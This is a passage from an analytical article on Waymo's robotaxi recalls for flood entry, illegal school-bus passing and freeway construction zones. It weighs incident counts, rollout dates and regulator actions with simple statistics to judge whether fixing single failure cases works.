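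Faster alerts address the failure in Atlanta, where the water rose before Waymo's restrictions took effect. It is less clear whether the fixes address the failure in San Antonio, where the car detected the water but didn't stop. Better detection would help if the planner kept the car moving because the estimate of the water was too uncertain, but neither article mentions a change to the rule for stopping.

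The weeks without customers can't have shown much about floods either. San Antonio has only a few dozen Waymos. If 40 cars had each met one flood and all had stopped, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 7%, and higher if the floods all came from one storm. If it didn't flood, those weeks tested only ordinary driving.

A winter without flood incidents would also be hard to interpret. If the restrictions are still in force, the cars meet few floods, so the lack of incidents is evidence for the restrictions and the software together, not for the software alone. The clearest public sign of changed behaviour is the car that stopped before spouting manholes in San Francisco in November, but that was a single encounter on a city street, and the defect applied to higher-speed roads.

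### The school bus recall

Recall 25E084 has a longer record after the fix. Waymo deployed the new software in stages to 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. On 20 November, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) alleged that Waymos had illegally passed the school district's buses 19 times that school year. Five of the violations came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

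The dates don't support that conclusion for those five violations. All 19 violations happened between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so the five fell within the rollout, when some cars still had the old software. But Waymo's assurance was premature, because the rollout only began on the day of its letter.

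Violations that occur after a fix are better evidence of whether it worked. There was one on 1 December, and a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* took it as proof that the changes had not resolved the issue. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which bring the total to 24.

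| Period | Software on the cars | Violations in Austin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 August to 4 November 2025 | Before the fix | 14 |
| 5 to 14 November | Old on some cars, new on others | 5 |
| 17 November to 12 January 2026 | Fixed | 5 |

Waymos committed about 1.5 school-bus violations a week up to 14 November, and five in total over the next eight weeks. At an unchanged rate, those eight weeks would have produced 12, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would be about 2%. But schools close for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If only five of the eight weeks had classes, the expected number falls to 7.5, and the chance of five or fewer rises to 24%. How strongly the five violations suggest that the fix reduced the rate therefore depends on how often the cars met a stopped bus.

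Waymo said at the time that its performance had materially improved. In December, it had said that the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, and it had refused to suspend service around schools (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

Waymo's correction to how its software weighs reasons to move off could not have prevented the violation of 12 January, which had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, says an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

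Some of the violations probably had other causes from the start. Waymo linked 12 citations to its defect, which leaves out at least 7 of Austin's first 19 violations.

In its November 2026 query, which covers 2,895 cars, NHTSA is also examining what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the rollout. More incidents can follow a fix even if the fix helps, because the cars are meeting more buses or more people are reporting incidents.

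Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). This is consistent with NHTSA's count if the incidents after the fix cluster in the winter. About 20 school weeks without a citation would put the upper bound on the citation rate at 3/20, or 0.15 a week, a tenth of the rate in Austin the previous autumn. That would be a real improvement, provided that the cars still drive near buses at school times and the cameras still catch violations. It would also suggest that the November 2025 update was not enough and that a later change was.

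### The construction-zone recall

Waymo has had to repair the same kind of failure on freeways at least twice. Its first report on recall 26E035, filed with NHTSA on 17 June 2026, begins with six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them. It restricted freeway driving again after the seven Bay Area cars drove between cones on 18 May.

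An amended report to NHTSA, dated 2 July, describes the final remedy. The new software gives construction zones more priority, recognises them better, and slows the car if it may already be inside one. Waymo also changed how it identifies planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help. All cars capable of driverless operation had the software by 29 June.

The report dates the first return to freeways to 25 June. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on 30 July that public freeway rides were resuming in Phoenix, with the Bay Area and Los Angeles to follow within days. The gap of about a month suggests that Waymo first ran the cars without the public, which is a sensible way to stage a return.

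It lasted about 14 weeks. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes two incidents that ended it. On 5 November, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, until an officer swerved in front of it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesman attributes the decision to an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars repeatedly entered zones with workers, vehicles and equipment. He says the latest incidents happened after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the May events. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt on Route 101 and called the episodes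 largely isolated. It also paused freeway service in its other markets, but says it still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

Counting cars exaggerates how much evidence there is. The 13 events in the recall report happened on three days, and cars that follow one another through the same cones are close to a single test. Grouped this way, there were three separate failures in just over five weeks of spring and one in the 14 weeks after the return. These counts suggest progress, but only weakly, because the recall report mentions other events without listing them, the spring period starts and ends with a failure, which inflates its rate, and the number of construction zones the cars passed in either period is not public. The regulator could accept that the rate had fallen and still find it too high for people working beside live traffic.

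Before freeways reopen, the DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo can gather this evidence much faster than evidence about floods. Fifty supervised cars that each pass five construction zones a day would have 3,000 encounters in 12 days. The test would be much weaker, though, if they passed the same 20 zones 150 times each instead of 3,000 different ones.

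### Does fixing single cases work?

The school bus and construction records support two quite different readings. One is that patching single cases fails, because each update corrects the situation engineers have studied and the car then makes the same kind of mistake in a slightly different one. A car that had learned why it must not pass a stopped school bus would not need a separate correction for each way of getting it wrong.

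The other interpretation is that a fleet still learns faster than human drivers do. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days. A person who gets stuck in a flood may never drive into one again, but other drivers, including new ones, don't learn from it.

Austin's police, by contrast, compared Waymo unfavorably with human drivers. The school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all drivers, and an assistant chief said that about 98% of those who received one in the first semester did not receive a second, whereas Waymo had 24. This is weaker evidence of human learning than it seems. If 700,000 people drive in the area, 7,000 violations amount to about 1 for every 100 drivers, so nearly all drivers who received one would avoid a second even if they had learned nothing. Drivers on bus routes face a higher risk, so some of them may well have learned. The comparison also treats Waymo's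 whole fleet as one driver, which is fair for judging whether Waymo corrected its software but not for judging whether a Waymo is more dangerous than the car next to it. On 12 January, for example, five other vehicles passed the same bus that a Waymo did.

Shared software also spreads mistakes, such as the school bus fault in the August 2025 release, so fast updates help only if they remove more failures than they introduce.

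How much a patch achieves depends on how many causes a failure has. If one cause accounts for 60% of flood entries, fixing it leaves 40%. If there are 100 equally common causes, fixing one leaves 99%. A statistical rule known as the Good–Turing estimate gives the chance that the next failure will have a cause nobody has seen:

chance of a new cause ≈ causes seen exactly once / total failures

If engineers trace 20 failures to their causes and 5 of those causes have appeared only once, the chance that the next failure will have a new cause is about 25%. If this chance stays high after many fixes, fixing causes one at a time is not enough, and the developer should change the general design or keep the car out of those conditions. Waymo has not published enough about the causes of its incidents for outsiders to calculate this chance.

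The records so far are evidence against the strong form of either reading. The November 2025 school bus update and the June 2026 construction update were both incomplete, and Waymo told Austin too early that the bus problem was solved. But if the company's statement about citations is right, repeated fixes eventually worked for school buses, which are common enough to provide steady feedback. Floods provide much less feedback, so even if patching works equally well for them, confirming that will take much longer.

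To tell whether patching works, outsiders would need the number of failures per encounter with a rare condition before and after each update, and the cause of each failure. If patching works, the rate will fall with successive updates, including in places and conditions that engineers left out of the training data; otherwise, it will stay roughly level while the causes change.

NHTSA asked for much of this in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), including the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, the software version in every incident, the causes, all related tests and simulations, and the date of every relevant change. With the encounter counts, the agency could determine whether Austin's five later violations were an improvement.

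Comparing robotaxis with human drivers requires the same counts for both. Austin's school buses already carry cameras that record illegal passes, and the school district could also use them to count the vehicles that stop. There is no equivalent record for floods, but cameras at a few low-water crossings could record how many human drivers and how many robotaxis turn back, and how many of each drive in.
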